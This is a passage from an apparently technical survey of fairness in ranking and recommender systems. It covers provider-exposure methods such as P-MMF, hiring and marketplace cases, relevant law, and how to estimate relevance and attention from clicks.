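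Their method had the best trade-offs in every comparison. They point out that this is expected, since each test scored the methods on the same quantity that theirs maximised. The tests show that the algorithm works, but not that the Gini index is the right measure.

### Helping the least exposed provider first

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *P-MMF*, argue for the max-min rule on the grounds that weak providers make up most of a platform and may leave without support. Their objective is

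$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\text{value of user }t\text{'s list})+\lambda\min_p\frac{e_p}{\gamma_p}$$

where *e*ₚ is the number of places provider *p* gets over *T* visits and γₚ is the provider's weight, which also acts as a cap on *e*ₚ.

FairRec and the Frank–Wolfe methods compute everyone's lists together, but users arrive one at a time. P-MMF therefore keeps a penalty for each provider, subtracts it from the scores of that provider's items and shows the top *K*. After each visit, it updates the penalties, lowering them for providers with little exposure. Since there is one penalty per provider, the extra computation hardly grows with the catalogue. With 200,000 items, P-MMF took about 18 milliseconds per visit on a graphics processor. Xu and colleagues also prove that its shortfall from the best plan possible with full knowledge of who will visit grows no faster than the square root of *T*.

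On a small sample of Yelp data, max-min raised the exposure of the least exposed 60% of providers by 13% to 19% across three values of λ, and a sum of logs raised it by 10% to 16%. This is weak evidence for max-min, because the same λ means different things in the two formulas. A fair comparison would choose each λ so that users lose the same amount under both formulas.

On four full datasets, P-MMF scored 0.6% to 2% higher on its own objective than the best rival in all but one comparison, where it led by 10.9%. The caps complicate these results, because tight caps spread exposure widely whatever the max-min term does. On Yelp, where the "providers" were 23 cities, no city could get more than about 4% above its share of the catalogue.

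Max-min also depends only on how the worst-off fare. It gives the same score to exposures of 1, 1 and 8 as to exposures of 1, 4 and 5, although the second division raises one of the poorest providers from 1 to 4. A sum of logs would score the second higher.

#### Learning from the results over time

Items that nobody sees collect no clicks, so the system never learns whether users would like them. *LTP-MMF* (2023) extends the max-min method to deal with this feedback loop. It treats recommendation as a bandit problem, in which a program learns by trying options and observing the rewards. It therefore shows some items in order to learn more about them.

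In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a program learns from the rewards of a whole series of decisions and keeps separate rewards for separate aims, such as clicks and listening time. This suits effects that take time, like a new artist building an audience, whereas P-MMF only counts places within a fixed period. The separate rewards still have to be combined, and Do and Usunier note that some researchers have used generalised Gini weights for that too. Those systems typically combined fewer than 20 rewards, while a fair ranking may need one for every user and every item.

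### Giving a trained system a new target

Platforms change their targets for provider exposure, and retraining a large recommender each time is expensive. In *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, Li and Hong (2026) keep the trained model fixed and train only a small neural network that adds a correction to each item's score for each user. The network's loss is a weighted sum of a smoothed NDCG loss and the distance between providers' actual and target shares of exposure. This distance combines gaps between groups of providers with gaps within groups, and the platform can weight the two separately.

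| Data | NDCG before and after | Gini index before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty products | 0.100, 0.094 | 0.726, 0.628 |
| Amazon films and TV | 0.114, 0.107 | 0.773, 0.640 |
| Beer ratings | 0.495, 0.428 | 0.942, 0.847 |

Li and Hong's method reduced accuracy by about 6% on the Amazon data and 13% on the beer ratings, although they call the loss negligible. It still kept more accuracy than the eight other fairness methods in most of the comparisons, and it had the lowest Gini index on all three datasets.

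Their target also shows how a simple rule for groups can have odd results for individuals. They split providers into the most exposed 20%, the middle 60% and the least exposed 20%, and aimed to give each group a third of the exposure. If the system hit that target exactly, the average provider in the bottom group would get three times as much exposure as the average provider in the middle group.

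Targets can differ for each provider as well. *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) gives every provider *i* an expected gain *y*ᵢ and requires actual gains *G*ᵢ to be in proportion:

$$\frac{G_i}{y_i}=\frac{G_j}{y_j}\quad\text{for every pair of providers}$$

This can reflect real differences in need. It also gives providers a reason to exaggerate, if the platform takes the expected gains from them.

### Items in limited supply

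Unlike a song, which any number of people can listen to, a given flat can go to only one renter. Shafiloo, Stratigi and Stefanidis, in *A Survey on Multisided Fairness in Recommender Systems*, point out that recommending tickets, appointments or hotel rooms is therefore a problem of allocation as well as ranking. If ten people see the same flat at the top of their lists, the landlord gets ten units of exposure, but the recommendation is useless to nine of them.

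Fairness between users then depends on who gets the item and who has missed out before. In their survey, Shafiloo and colleagues describe a 2024 method that compensates users in later sessions for preferred items they could not get. A 2026 system, EQUALI, uses past allocations to share limited items more fairly among users while also considering providers. The survey found little other work on the problem.

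*Give the Long-tail More SPACE* (2026) studies recommendations of places to visit, where each place has a capacity and each user can travel only so far. Finding the best allocation is NP-hard, even without a fairness rule. A rule that guarantees exposure to little-known places can do harm if it ignores distance, because users cannot reach many of the places they are shown, and those places gain no visitors from the extra exposure. The paper proves that the resulting loss, measured as the best possible benefit divided by the benefit under the rule, has no upper limit. For example, if half of all recommendations go to places that users cannot reach and the rest are as good as before, the ratio is 2. If 90% do, it is 10.

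### Who chooses the weights

One objection to all these formulas is that a setting such as λ = 0.3 makes a moral choice look like a technical detail. Whether a small loss for many listeners is worth a living for a few musicians is a question about values.

Every ranking involves a choice about how much providers count relative to users, and a weight makes that choice explicit, so users, providers and regulators can debate it. Sorting by relevance gives providers a weight of zero. Guaranteeing each business at least 261 places also implies a trade-off, but doesn't specify the rate of exchange. With *w* = 0.33 and the logarithm, the site would give up about 0.49 units of user benefit for each extra unit of exposure to a provider who has 1, but only 0.05 for a provider who has 9.

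The reply works only if people can tell what the weight means, and that depends on the units. If the site counted exposure in tens, the threshold for B would stay at 0.33 under the logarithm but rise from 0.11 to 0.56 under max-min, although nothing had changed for anyone. It is also unclear what user benefit means. Do and colleagues warn that clicks and likes are only stand-ins for what people value, and that the method assumes these can be compared between users.

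Choosing a measure of inequality also involves a value judgement. In *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) scored fairness methods with a family of measures that can emphasise either providers with very little exposure or those with a great deal. Shifting the emphasis from one group to the other often reversed the order in which the methods ranked. Li and Hong's adapter also had conflicting results on the beauty products, where it lowered the Gini index but raised the coefficient of variation, another measure of inequality, from 2.07 to 2.25.

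A site should therefore publish how its weights affect people along with the weights themselves. Do and colleagues leave the choice of weights to whoever runs the system, but they report the consequences. In a test on recommending friends to 13,000 Twitter users, lowering α from 1 to −5 raised the total benefit of the worst-off tenth from 120 to 280 but cut the total for all users from about 17,000 to 6,400. Many people who couldn't judge whether −5 is a fair value for α could form a view on that trade-off.

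## Choosing a notion for hiring, marketplaces, music and news

A site could show employers the six job candidates in any of the ways below and truthfully call the result fair by some test. DetGreedy produces the alternating list. The even mix uses the pair of lists that gives women and men equal exposure with the least loss of ranking quality.

| Test | Sorted list | Alternating list | Even mix | Random order |
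|---|---|---|---|---|
| FA\*IR's coin test (*p* = 0.5, α = 0.1) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| LinkedIn's floor and ceiling | Fail | Pass | Pass | Passes in 40% of draws |
| Equal exposure for women and men | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Group exposure proportional to relevance | Fail | Fail | Men 2% short | Men 2% short |
| Each candidate's exposure proportional to relevance | Fail | Fail | Fail | Within 4% |
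| Expected exposure, with each score as its own grade | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Equal between-group accuracy, if employers choose all six equally often | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| DCG lost | 0 | 0.16% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Every order of these six people passes the coin test, because the test requires one woman in the first four places and there are only three men. The sorted list passes one other test, the only one that the random order always fails.

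### Two beliefs about the scores

Much of this disagreement comes from different beliefs about what a relevance score measures. The survey by Zehlike and colleagues uses a model by Sorelle Friedler and others that separates a person's true qualities, which nobody can observe, from measurements such as test scores and from the decisions based on them. People who believe "what you see is what you get" think the measurements are close to the truth. People who believe "we are all equal" attribute any gap between groups' scores to faulty measurement. In 2015, white students averaged 534 on the maths section of the SAT and black students averaged 428. Someone with the first belief would see a gap in mathematical ability, while someone with the second would blame the schools and the test.

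Exposure proportional to relevance suits the first belief, and equal exposure suits the second. But a score can be accurate and still reflect an earlier injustice, for example if one group learned less maths because its schools were worse. Correcting inaccurate scores gives employers better candidates, whereas compensating for an earlier injustice means employers give up some candidate quality now so that people's chances over a lifetime are more equal.

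One philosophical answer to the second case, luck egalitarianism, is to compare people only with others who faced the same circumstances. A site could do this by ranking each group separately and taking the best from each. The even mix has the same effect, since A and D, the top man and the top woman, share the first two places equally.

Later results can sometimes narrow the choice of notion. In the DELTR experiments, for example, engineering students' later results showed that admissions scores undervalued the protected group. Where nobody can observe later results, the site is relying on a belief and should state it.

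### Hiring

Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, interviewed 40 people about a Danish recruitment agency whose software suggests candidates from more than 160,000 CVs: ten recruiters, 16 other employees, nine job seekers and five companies. Most defined fairness in terms of individuals, saying that anyone with the right qualifications deserved the same treatment. They talked more about groups when asked how they would check a list of 20 names, and many wanted the shortlist to have the same mix of groups as the qualified pool. One job seeker said that a shortlist of nurses with equal numbers of men and women would over-represent men. Only one person fully supported equal quotas.

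These views favour setting a target based on the pool of people who match the job, as LinkedIn does, over a fixed 50%. The sample was small and came through a single agency, so it is a guide to how people reason about hiring but does not measure public opinion.

Kaya and Bogers turn the individual view into a rule that every qualified candidate should have the same probability of reaching recruiters. If all six candidates are qualified, a random order meets this rule but breaks LinkedIn's floor 60% of the time. A site can satisfy both the rule and the floor by shuffling the men and women separately, putting one man and one woman in each pair of places, and tossing a coin for who goes first in each pair. Every candidate then has a one-in-six chance of each place, and every list meets the floor and ceiling. This lowers DCG by 0.8%, the same as a random order does.

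That is a good solution when scores are nearly equal. If the groups' scores differed widely, it would reduce the ranking's relevance far more, and the site would have to decide whether to trust the scores. Exposure in proportion to merit is easiest to defend when the score has predicted job performance equally well for both groups. Kaya and Bogers point out that the word "qualified" can hide the same problem, because women's training and work history may differ from men's in fields that men have long dominated.

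#### What the law compares

American employment law mostly compares selection rates, so the result for a ranking depends on how many of the top places count as being selected. If an employer interviews the first four people, the women's selection rate is 33% of the men's on the sorted list, far below the four-fifths guideline, and equal to the men's on the alternating list.

Federal policy on such comparisons changed in April 2025, when an executive order directed agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern neutral practices with unequal effects. The order did not repeal the statute, so workers can still sue over disparate impact. Reordering candidates by gender still carries the legal risk raised by *Ricci v. DeStefano*.

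New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools and a public summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor can instead use the share of each group that scores above the median. Here, all three men and none of the women score above the median, so the women's ratio is zero. Re-ranking would not change this ratio, because it leaves the scores the same. The law sets no minimum ratio. Under the city's guidance, the law does not cover tools that search for people who have not applied, which is how recruiters often use LinkedIn.

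The EU's AI Act lists systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk. Their providers must examine training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. The Act contains no formula for a fair ranking, so a company has to choose one and defend it.

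An audit with several measures may give a mixed result. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the staffing firm ManpowerGroup that uses language models to write CVs that differ only in signals such as gender, age or disability. In its example, with five jobs and 100 basic CVs, changes in scores and in who reached the shortlist stayed within the audit's limits. Measures of rank changes and ranking quality gave borderline results, one of them for CVs with no demographic signal. That result suggests that the limit was too sensitive or that the ranker had a fault unrelated to bias.

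### Whether a fairer list changes who gets chosen

All these rules control what employers see. To test how the order of candidates affects whom employers choose, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, asked 1,079 online workers to act as employers and choose four of ten candidates for each of three jobs. The profiles came from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and each list had seven men and three women. Participants saw the candidates in TaskRabbit's order, in a random order or in DetGreedy's order, which put the women in places 2, 4 and 6. The table shows the percentage of chosen candidates who were women.

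| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit, DetGreedy | All four choices: TaskRabbit, random, DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving help | 10.3, 27.7 | 23.3, 27.3, 28.5 |
| Event staffing | 15.6, 28.7 | 29.9, 30.5, 32.4 |
| Shopping | 20.7, 27.8 | 28.5, 31.3, 32.9 |

DetGreedy greatly increased the number of women chosen first, but had much less effect on which four people were chosen. For moving help and shopping, a random order produced most of that gain.

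The effect also depended on the candidates and the job. When the women had completed far fewer tasks than the men, DetGreedy raised the women's share of choices for moving help only from 16.5% to 18.4%. When the profiles were similar, their share rose from 11.9% to 21.6%. In one set of candidates for event staffing, women already received 49.2% of the choices, and their share fell slightly to 46.9%. When Sühr and colleagues swapped the genders, so that three men competed with seven women, the men did best in moving help, the job in which women had done worst. Part of the bias therefore came from the participants' ideas about who suits a job, and reordering the candidates does not remove that part.

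The participants were not real employers, and all ten candidates fitted on one screen. On a site with many pages, moving someone from page three to page one could matter far more. The study is good evidence that more exposure does not always lead to more selections, but it probably understates the effect of re-ranking in a long list.

Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), in *Fair ranking*, argue that exposure does not always bring a benefit, because its value depends on timing and on whether users discriminate. A candidate gains nothing from being shown after the vacancy is filled, and a restaurant gains more from being shown at dinner time than at four in the afternoon. Early exposure can also bring clicks that raise an item's later scores, so two sellers with equal total exposure may have had very different opportunities. A platform that can record interviews, sales or listens should compare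 those as well as exposure.

### Marketplaces

The case for dividing exposure equally is weaker in marketplaces than in hiring, even though a small shop that sells mainly through one website depends on exposure there for most of its income. Patro and his co-authors note that ideas of fair distribution usually concern goods people need for a decent life, such as jobs and education, and that one online sale may not qualify. Their point holds for a single sale but is less convincing when applied to a shop's entire livelihood. Exposure in proportion to merit is the more natural standard, provided that the platform can define merit.

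Merit could mean how well a product suits the buyer, or how good a deal it is. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, put both in one formula:

$$s=v-\alpha p$$

Here *v* is the product's estimated value to the buyer, *p* is its price and α is the weight on price. Suppose one lamp is worth €30 to a buyer and costs €20, while another is worth €26 and costs €12. With α = 0, the first lamp ranks higher, scoring 30 to the second's 26. With α = 1, the second ranks higher, scoring 14 to the first's 10. If the platform gives weight λ to buyers' gains and 1 − λ to sellers' gains, and all sellers have the same costs, then α = 2 − 1/λ. Equal weights make α zero, because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays. Ignoring price therefore amounts to weighting buyers' and sellers' gains equally.

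A seller's record is another possible measure of merit. *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, *Experimental Economics*, 2006) describes an experiment in which an established seller offered matched lots of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used his usual name. The postcards and the seller were the same, so a ranking based on revenue would have scored the new names too low. A record still helps buyers, who cannot otherwise tell a reliable newcomer from a fraud. It makes sense to use it, but also to reserve some places for new sellers, who cannot build a record without being seen.

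Exposure could also be divided by catalogue size, an option Li and colleagues mention in their work on provider exposure. Sellers can easily exploit this by duplicating listings, as Patro and his co-authors warn. If five sellers have one listing each and the platform divides exposure equally between listings, each seller gets 20%. If one of them lists the same product six times, that seller has six of the ten listings and gets 60%. Counting verified sellers instead of listings prevents this, unless sellers can open several accounts.

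#### When the platform is also a seller

The EU's Digital Markets Act bans the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from self-preferencing, which means ranking their own products more favourably than similar products from other firms. The exposure tests don't make this comparison. A platform's own products could get 40% of exposure because they are better, or 10% when they deserve 5%. A matched-pair test is closer to the legal rule, because buyers' responses can show whether the platform's products are scored higher than they deserve.

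Franck and Peitz argue that self-preferencing is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm to competition. A platform can also favour an outside seller who pays a higher commission, or demote sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere. They add that firms respond to a ranking rule by changing their prices or leaving the market. A study that assumes fixed prices may find a benefit where there is a loss. A fairness score computed from one week's lists can therefore give a regulator a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of harm.

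### Music

Interviews with musicians offer little support for giving every artist equal exposure. In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) found that gender was one of the main concerns of the artists they interviewed, who stressed that recommendations should give women more exposure. In a related paper, *What Is Fair?*, they report that artists also raised reaching an audience, transparency, popularity bias and quotas for local music. The artists agreed on some topics but not others. The interviews were few, so they are better evidence of what to measure than of how much exposure each group should get.

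Jessie Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Recommend Me?*, designed fairness measures with the people whose content or profiles an app recommends, holding focus groups with content creators and dating-app users. These providers can point out harms that a platform's engineers would not think to count, but they also have an interest in getting more exposure.

A target for women's share of exposure, introduced gradually, fits these concerns better than an equal share for every song. Individual artists may also need a minimum amount of exposure, because those with no audience may stop making music.

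*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives a small example of that risk. Three creators start with 95%, 5% and 0% of exposure, and each stays on the platform with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-100(\text{exposure}-0.10)}}$$

The second creator has a 0.5% chance of staying. A minimum of 10% raises this to 50%, and a minimum of 13% raises it to 95%. But the same minimum applies to the third creator, whose work has little value for any user. A service could avoid recommending much of this low-value work by giving every new artist a trial and keeping the minimum only for those who find some listeners. The trial has to reach people who might like the music, or good artists with unusual styles will fail it.

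### News and social media

Exposure in proportion to readers' interest is a reasonable starting point for news. Giving every source equal exposure would ignore the quality of its reporting. But clicks are a poor measure of merit if sensational stories attract more of them. Any balance between sources also has to hold within hours, because extra exposure next month is of little use to a report on today's vote.

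*Democracy Needs Reach* (Brown, 2026) instead proposes a guaranteed minimum of reach for political speech by ordinary people. Brown argues that citizens need an equal opportunity to influence politics as well as an equal vote, and that this requires a chance to be heard. According to research Brown cites, the top 20% of Twitter users had more than 96% of all followers. Ideally, two people with equal ambition and equally interesting views would have the same chance of an audience. Platforms cannot tell whether someone has low reach because of unfair disadvantages or because nobody is interested, so Brown would give people the benefit of the doubt.

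In Brown's illustration, each verified account would be guaranteed at least 500 views per post on up to ten political posts a week, for a maximum guarantee of 5,000 views. The limit on posts removes the reward for posting endlessly. The platform would show the posts to people with a relevant interest or location, and its existing rules on harmful content would still apply.

Whether a platform can meet this guarantee depends on how many people post. If everyone used the full allowance, each user would have to see 5,000 guaranteed posts a week, or 714 a day. If one user in a hundred did so, each user would have to see about seven a day. A platform would have to lower the guarantee as participation grew, so it cannot give users a right to a fixed number of views.

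Brown considers the objection that platforms are private property and replies that owners of spaces with a public function, such as cafés, already have limited rights to exclude people. A stronger objection is that users should control their own feeds. Someone who follows only friends and football may not want to see political posts from seven strangers a day, and those strangers are not heard if people scroll past their posts. A small allowance that users can reduce would respect both users' control and strangers' interest in being heard better than a large compulsory one. Brown also discusses a cap on reach, but notes that it could stop a video of police brutality from spreading.

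*Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting* (2026) offers some evidence that guaranteeing each item a minimum number of views need not make a feed less relevant. It models a Munich scheme in which 7,134 citizens could support 459 proposals for public spending. The minimum was half of the roughly 97 views each proposal would get if views were divided equally. Sorting by popularity brought only 7–8% of proposals up to the minimum, while a random order brought 98% and the paper's own method, FairFeed, brought all of them. FairFeed also matched proposals to citizens' interests, so people viewed about 5.2 proposals each, compared with at most 3.8 under current designs.

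These figures assume that people stop browsing when proposals become irrelevant, which favours a method built to keep them relevant. The paper also judges FairFeed by the same minimum that FairFeed uses to decide which proposals to boost. Still, a guaranteed minimum suits public budgets unusually well, because citizens cannot support a proposal they have never seen.

### What the people choosing a metric say

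Engineers working to a deadline usually choose the fairness metric. *RecSys Fairness Metrics* (Smith and Beattie, 2022) describes the difficulties, drawing on interviews with practitioners and earlier research. A team may feel pressed to pick any metric to get started. Most engineers have no training in ethics, and two teams in one company can adopt conflicting measures. An existing decision tree did not help much, because it was made for yes-or-no classifiers and assumed that users knew terms such as "punitive" and "assistive" interventions.

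Smith and Beattie suggest first writing down the harm the system could do, then looking for a measure that captures it. This is better than starting from a list of formulas, since "small sellers close because nobody sees them" and "women need higher scores to get the same rank" are different harms that need different tests.

### A decision procedure

The questions below put that advice in order. A site may need more than one of the notions they lead to.

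1. **Who could be harmed?** If it is the people reading the lists, compare the quality of the lists that different users get. If it is the people or firms in the lists, continue.
2. **Does a law or contract already prescribe a comparison?** Calculate that first, such as selection rates in hiring or the treatment of a gatekeeper's own products. Passing it does not settle the other questions.
3. **Is the complaint that the system misjudges a group's items?** Use matched pairs to test the scores, and pairwise accuracy to test whether users who want those items can find them.
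4. **Would a very small audience do serious harm, such as closing a shop or silencing a citizen?** Guarantee a minimum, after checking that there are enough places to pay for it.
5. **Is there good reason to think that group gaps in the scores come from biased measurement or earlier injustice?** Use equal exposure between groups, or a target share based on the qualified pool. If the scores have proved accurate and no such correction is intended, use exposure proportional to relevance. If the scores are too close to separate people reliably, treat those people as tied and give them equal expected exposure.
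6. **Will users see only one list, or many?** For a single list, require the target share in every prefix. Over many lists, balance exposure, within hours for news and before the vacancy closes for jobs.
7. **Can the site observe what providers gain?** If so, compare interviews, sales or listens between groups after the change. If exposure has become fairer and these have not, look for the cause in users' choices, the profiles or the timing before changing the ranking again.

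## Estimating relevance, attention and group membership

Every fairness definition relies on how relevant each item is, how much attention each position in the ranking gets and which group each provider belongs to. Nobody observes these directly, so sites have to estimate them, and an error in any of the three can make an unfair list pass a fairness test.

### Relevance from clicks

Most sites estimate relevance from clicks. In the click model that Singh and Joachims use, the chance that a user clicks an item is the chance that they look at it times the item's relevance. As *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) explains, a model trained on raw clicks therefore partly learns which items the old system displayed prominently.

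Treating click rates as relevance can completely hide unfair exposure. Suppose a site does this while showing every employer the six candidates in sorted order, and employers' attention to each position follows the logarithmic weights. The click rates run from 0.820 for A to 0.274 for F. Measured with click rates, the women get 4% more exposure per unit of relevance than the men, but measured with true relevance they get 43% less. Click rates already depend on exposure, so dividing exposure by them cancels most of the gap.

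Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, correct for this with inverse-propensity weighting. They divide each click by the chance that the user looked at that place, which they call the propensity. If an item has relevance *r* and users look at its place with probability *p*, its expected click rate is *pr*, and dividing by *p* leaves *r*. For F, 0.274/0.356 gives back 0.77. Their method uses the same correction to estimate how well a new ranking would have served past users:

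$$\hat R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{y\text{ clicked in search }i}\frac{\text{rank of }y\text{ in the new list}}{p_{\text{place of }y\text{ in the old list}}}$$

A lower score is better because it means the items users wanted are nearer the top. With logarithmic weights, a click at position 6 counts 2.8 times as much as a click at position 1. The correction works only if users had some chance of seeing every relevant item, so it cannot help items that the retrieval model missed.

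To measure the propensities, Joachims and his co-authors ran a week-long experiment on a search engine for scientific articles. For each search, they swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21 places. Comparing the top result's click rate at its new place with its click rate at the top shows how much less people look there. The lowest propensity was about 0.12 of the top one. A model trained on three weeks of corrected clicks then did significantly better in live use than the site's hand-tuned ranking. (The random pairs that Beutel and colleagues showed at places two and three avoid the need for propensities, but only for those pairs.)

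In simulations, overestimating how often people look at low places harmed ranking quality less than underestimating it did, but overestimating still matters for fairness. If the site assumes a 0.5 probability that employers look at place 6, when the true figure is 0.356, it estimates F's relevance at 0.55 instead of 0.77.

Accidental clicks cause a similar problem. Joachims and colleagues prove that they don't change which ranking is best, because more relevant items still come out ahead. But they do change the ratios between the items' estimated relevances. If users click 10% of the irrelevant items they look at, relevances of 0.8 and 0.2 are estimated as 0.82 and 0.28. Under a proportional rule, the first item should get four times as much exposure as the second, but it would get only about three times as much.

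#### Learning position bias and relevance together

Many companies use two-tower models, which learn position bias and relevance from the same clicks:

$$P(\text{click})=\sigma(\theta_k+\gamma_i)$$

Here θ is the effect of place *k*, γ is the relevance of item *i*, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, explain when relevance and place effects cannot be separated. If an item has only appeared in one place, raising its relevance by 1 and lowering the effect of its place by 1 gives the same predictions. Clicks therefore cannot show whether a candidate who is always last is unsuitable or just overlooked.

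Randomly swapping items separates the effect of position from that of relevance, and showing similar items in different positions can do the same. Even then, estimates can be misleading if the model leaves something out, such as a business rule that the old ranking followed. In simulations of three such omissions, the error in estimated position bias grew as the old ranking became less random.

### Can relevance stand in for merit?

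Exposure rules often use relevance to measure an item's merit. Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, list five properties that relevance scores need for this purpose. They tested scores learned from simulated clicks on two artificial datasets and one Wikipedia search, each with 50,000 items. They took the known relevance labels as true merit.

| Property | What it requires | Result on all three datasets |
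|---|---|---|
| Credibility | More deserving items get higher scores | Met |
| Consistency | Scores settle as training data grow | Met |
| Stability | Repeated training gives similar scores | Met |
| Comparability | Ratios between scores match ratios of merit | Not met for individual items |
| Availability | Every item has an unbiased score | Not met |

Comparability is the most serious failure. The rank correlations between estimated and true relevance were 0.09, 0.23 and 0.27, all below the researchers' threshold of 0.3. Typical scores rose with true relevance, so they passed the credibility test, but the scores for different levels of relevance overlapped heavily. The availability result matters less because the test compared continuous scores with labels that took at most five values, so their distributions were almost bound to differ.

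Group averages were much more accurate. On one artificial dataset, one group got 3.42 times as much exposure per unit of true relevance as the other, and 3.41 times as much per unit of estimated relevance. When Balagopalan and colleagues made the groups unequal in size, using estimated relevance changed this ratio by up to about 0.12 and sometimes made the system look fairer than it was. These small errors are only partly reassuring because the simulated users treated both groups alike, and errors caused by real employers avoiding women would not average out.

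Clicks also reflect only what the searcher values. An employer may want someone who will stay for years, while a candidate benefits most from being seen by employers likely to make an offer.

### Scores that are less certain for one group

Scores can be right on average for every group and still rank one group's qualified candidates too low to be reviewed. Rastogi and Joachims (2024), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, give the example of a college with 12,000 applicants for 500 places. The college has plenty of data on the 10,000 majority applicants, so its model gives 1,000 of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the rest 1%. The college has little data on the 2,000 minority applicants, so the model gives each of them 10%. About 200 of the minority applicants are qualified, but if staff read the files in order of score, they fill the class after about 556 files, all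 from majority applicants.

A minimum share based on the pool barely helps. If one file in six comes from a minority applicant, the first 600 files include 45% of the qualified majority applicants but only 5% of the qualified minority applicants. Checking whether exposure is proportional to average relevance does not reveal the problem, because the two groups' average scores are almost identical (0.099 and 0.100).

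Rastogi and Joachims propose that every prefix should contain the same share of each group's expected number of qualified people:

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in G_0\cap\text{top }k}p_i}{\sum_{i\in G_0}p_i}=\frac{\sum_{i\in G_1\cap\text{top }k}p_i}{\sum_{i\in G_1}p_i}\quad\text{for every }k$$

Here *p*ᵢ is person *i*'s estimated chance of being qualified. The Equal-Opportunity Ranking (EOR) algorithm sorts each group by score, then fills each place with the top remaining person from whichever group keeps the two sides closest to equal. The college's staff would read about 840 minority files and 462 majority files to find 500 qualified people, more than twice as many files as before. In return, they would find 42% of the qualified people in each group and collect data that could make later scores more certain.

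Rastogi and Joachims prove that the gap between the two sides never exceeds a fixed limit. That limit is 0.07 percentage points for the college but 34 points for the six candidates, because one person makes up about a third of a group. For the six candidates, EOR produces the same alternating list as DetGreedy.

They also tested the method on artificial groups of about 30 people. In the table, unfairness is the sum of the gaps over all prefixes, and usefulness is how much better the ranking finds relevant people than a random order does.

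| Method | Unfairness, large difference in certainty | Unfairness, small difference | Usefulness, large difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOR | 1.07 | 1.02 | 10.44 |
| Sorted by score | 15.41 | 2.63 | 12.11 |
| Places in proportion to group size | 11.09 | 2.42 | 10.07 |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 9.23 | 3.26 | 11.59 |
| FA\*IR | 13.33 | 2.95 | 11.98 |

EOR was bound to do well on a measure of its own rule, so it is more informative that the method kept 86% of the sorted list's usefulness. It also kept the gap near zero in a test on US census records, where the researchers checked the predictions against people's actual incomes.

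The rule depends on scores being accurate on average within each group, and on reviewers recognising qualified people when they read the files. If a model underestimates every minority applicant's score by half, the group's expected number of qualified people also falls by half. The two errors cancel in the formula, so the order stays the same. But if the model underestimates only the best minority applicants, the list can pass the test while those applicants stay near the bottom.

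### How steeply attention falls

Exposure figures also depend on the weight given to each place in the ranking, and not all studies use logarithmic weights. Biega and colleagues halved the weight at each place, as did Sun and colleagues in their private version of the method. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, reduced it by 1.5% at each place because they thought the logarithmic curve was too flat far down a list of 300.

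Attention weights can also be estimated from clicks. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) reports correction factors that rise from 1 to 2.51 over the first ten results of a real search engine. Dividing 1 by each factor gives an attention weight. The researchers first tried to learn the weights automatically, but the learned weights did not fall steadily with position, possibly because the data contained invalid or malicious clicks. They instead used the click rate at each position, which reflects the quality of the results there as well as the attention they receive.

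The table shows how much less exposure the women get than the men under each set of weights.

| Weights | Place 2 | Place 6 | Gap, sorted list | Gap, alternating list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, falling by 1.5% | 0.985 | 0.927 | 4% | 1.5% |
| Click-based | 0.840 | 0.541 | 33% | 9% |
| Logarithmic | 0.631 | 0.356 | 45% | 25% |
| Geometric, halving | 0.500 | 0.031 | 87.5% | 50% |

With weights that halve at each position, the men in the sorted list average (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.583 and the women average 0.073. If a site allowed a 10% gap, the alternating list could pass with click-based weights and fail with logarithmic ones.

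The even mix of two lists avoids this problem because the men and women swap places between the lists, which gives both groups equal exposure whatever the weights are. A site that is unsure of its weights has good reason to choose mirrored lists like these.

The choice of attention weights can also make a good list look unfair. In Rampisela's example, the relevances are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, and the attention weights are 1, 0, 0 and 0. One measure gives the best possible list an unfairness score of 0.2 instead of zero, because relevance and attention fall at different rates.

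#### Rows and grids

Kang and colleagues' analysis of gaze recordings showed that a single column of weights may not fit a page of carousels, or swipeable rows. The recordings came from RecGaze, which the researchers believe is the only public eye-tracking dataset for these layouts. de Leon-Martinez, Kang and colleagues (2025) describe in *RecGaze* how they collected it. The findings cover people browsing freely on one design, and Kang and colleagues warn that results may differ for other layouts, tasks and individuals.

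de Leon-Martinez (2025), in *Riding the Carousel*, also examined how a preference for certain genres affects where people look next. If preferences guide attention, two users will give the same place different amounts of it, and no single set of weights will suit both. A site with a grid layout should measure attention by row and column, and separately for the users it most needs to compare.

### Guessing gender and ethnicity

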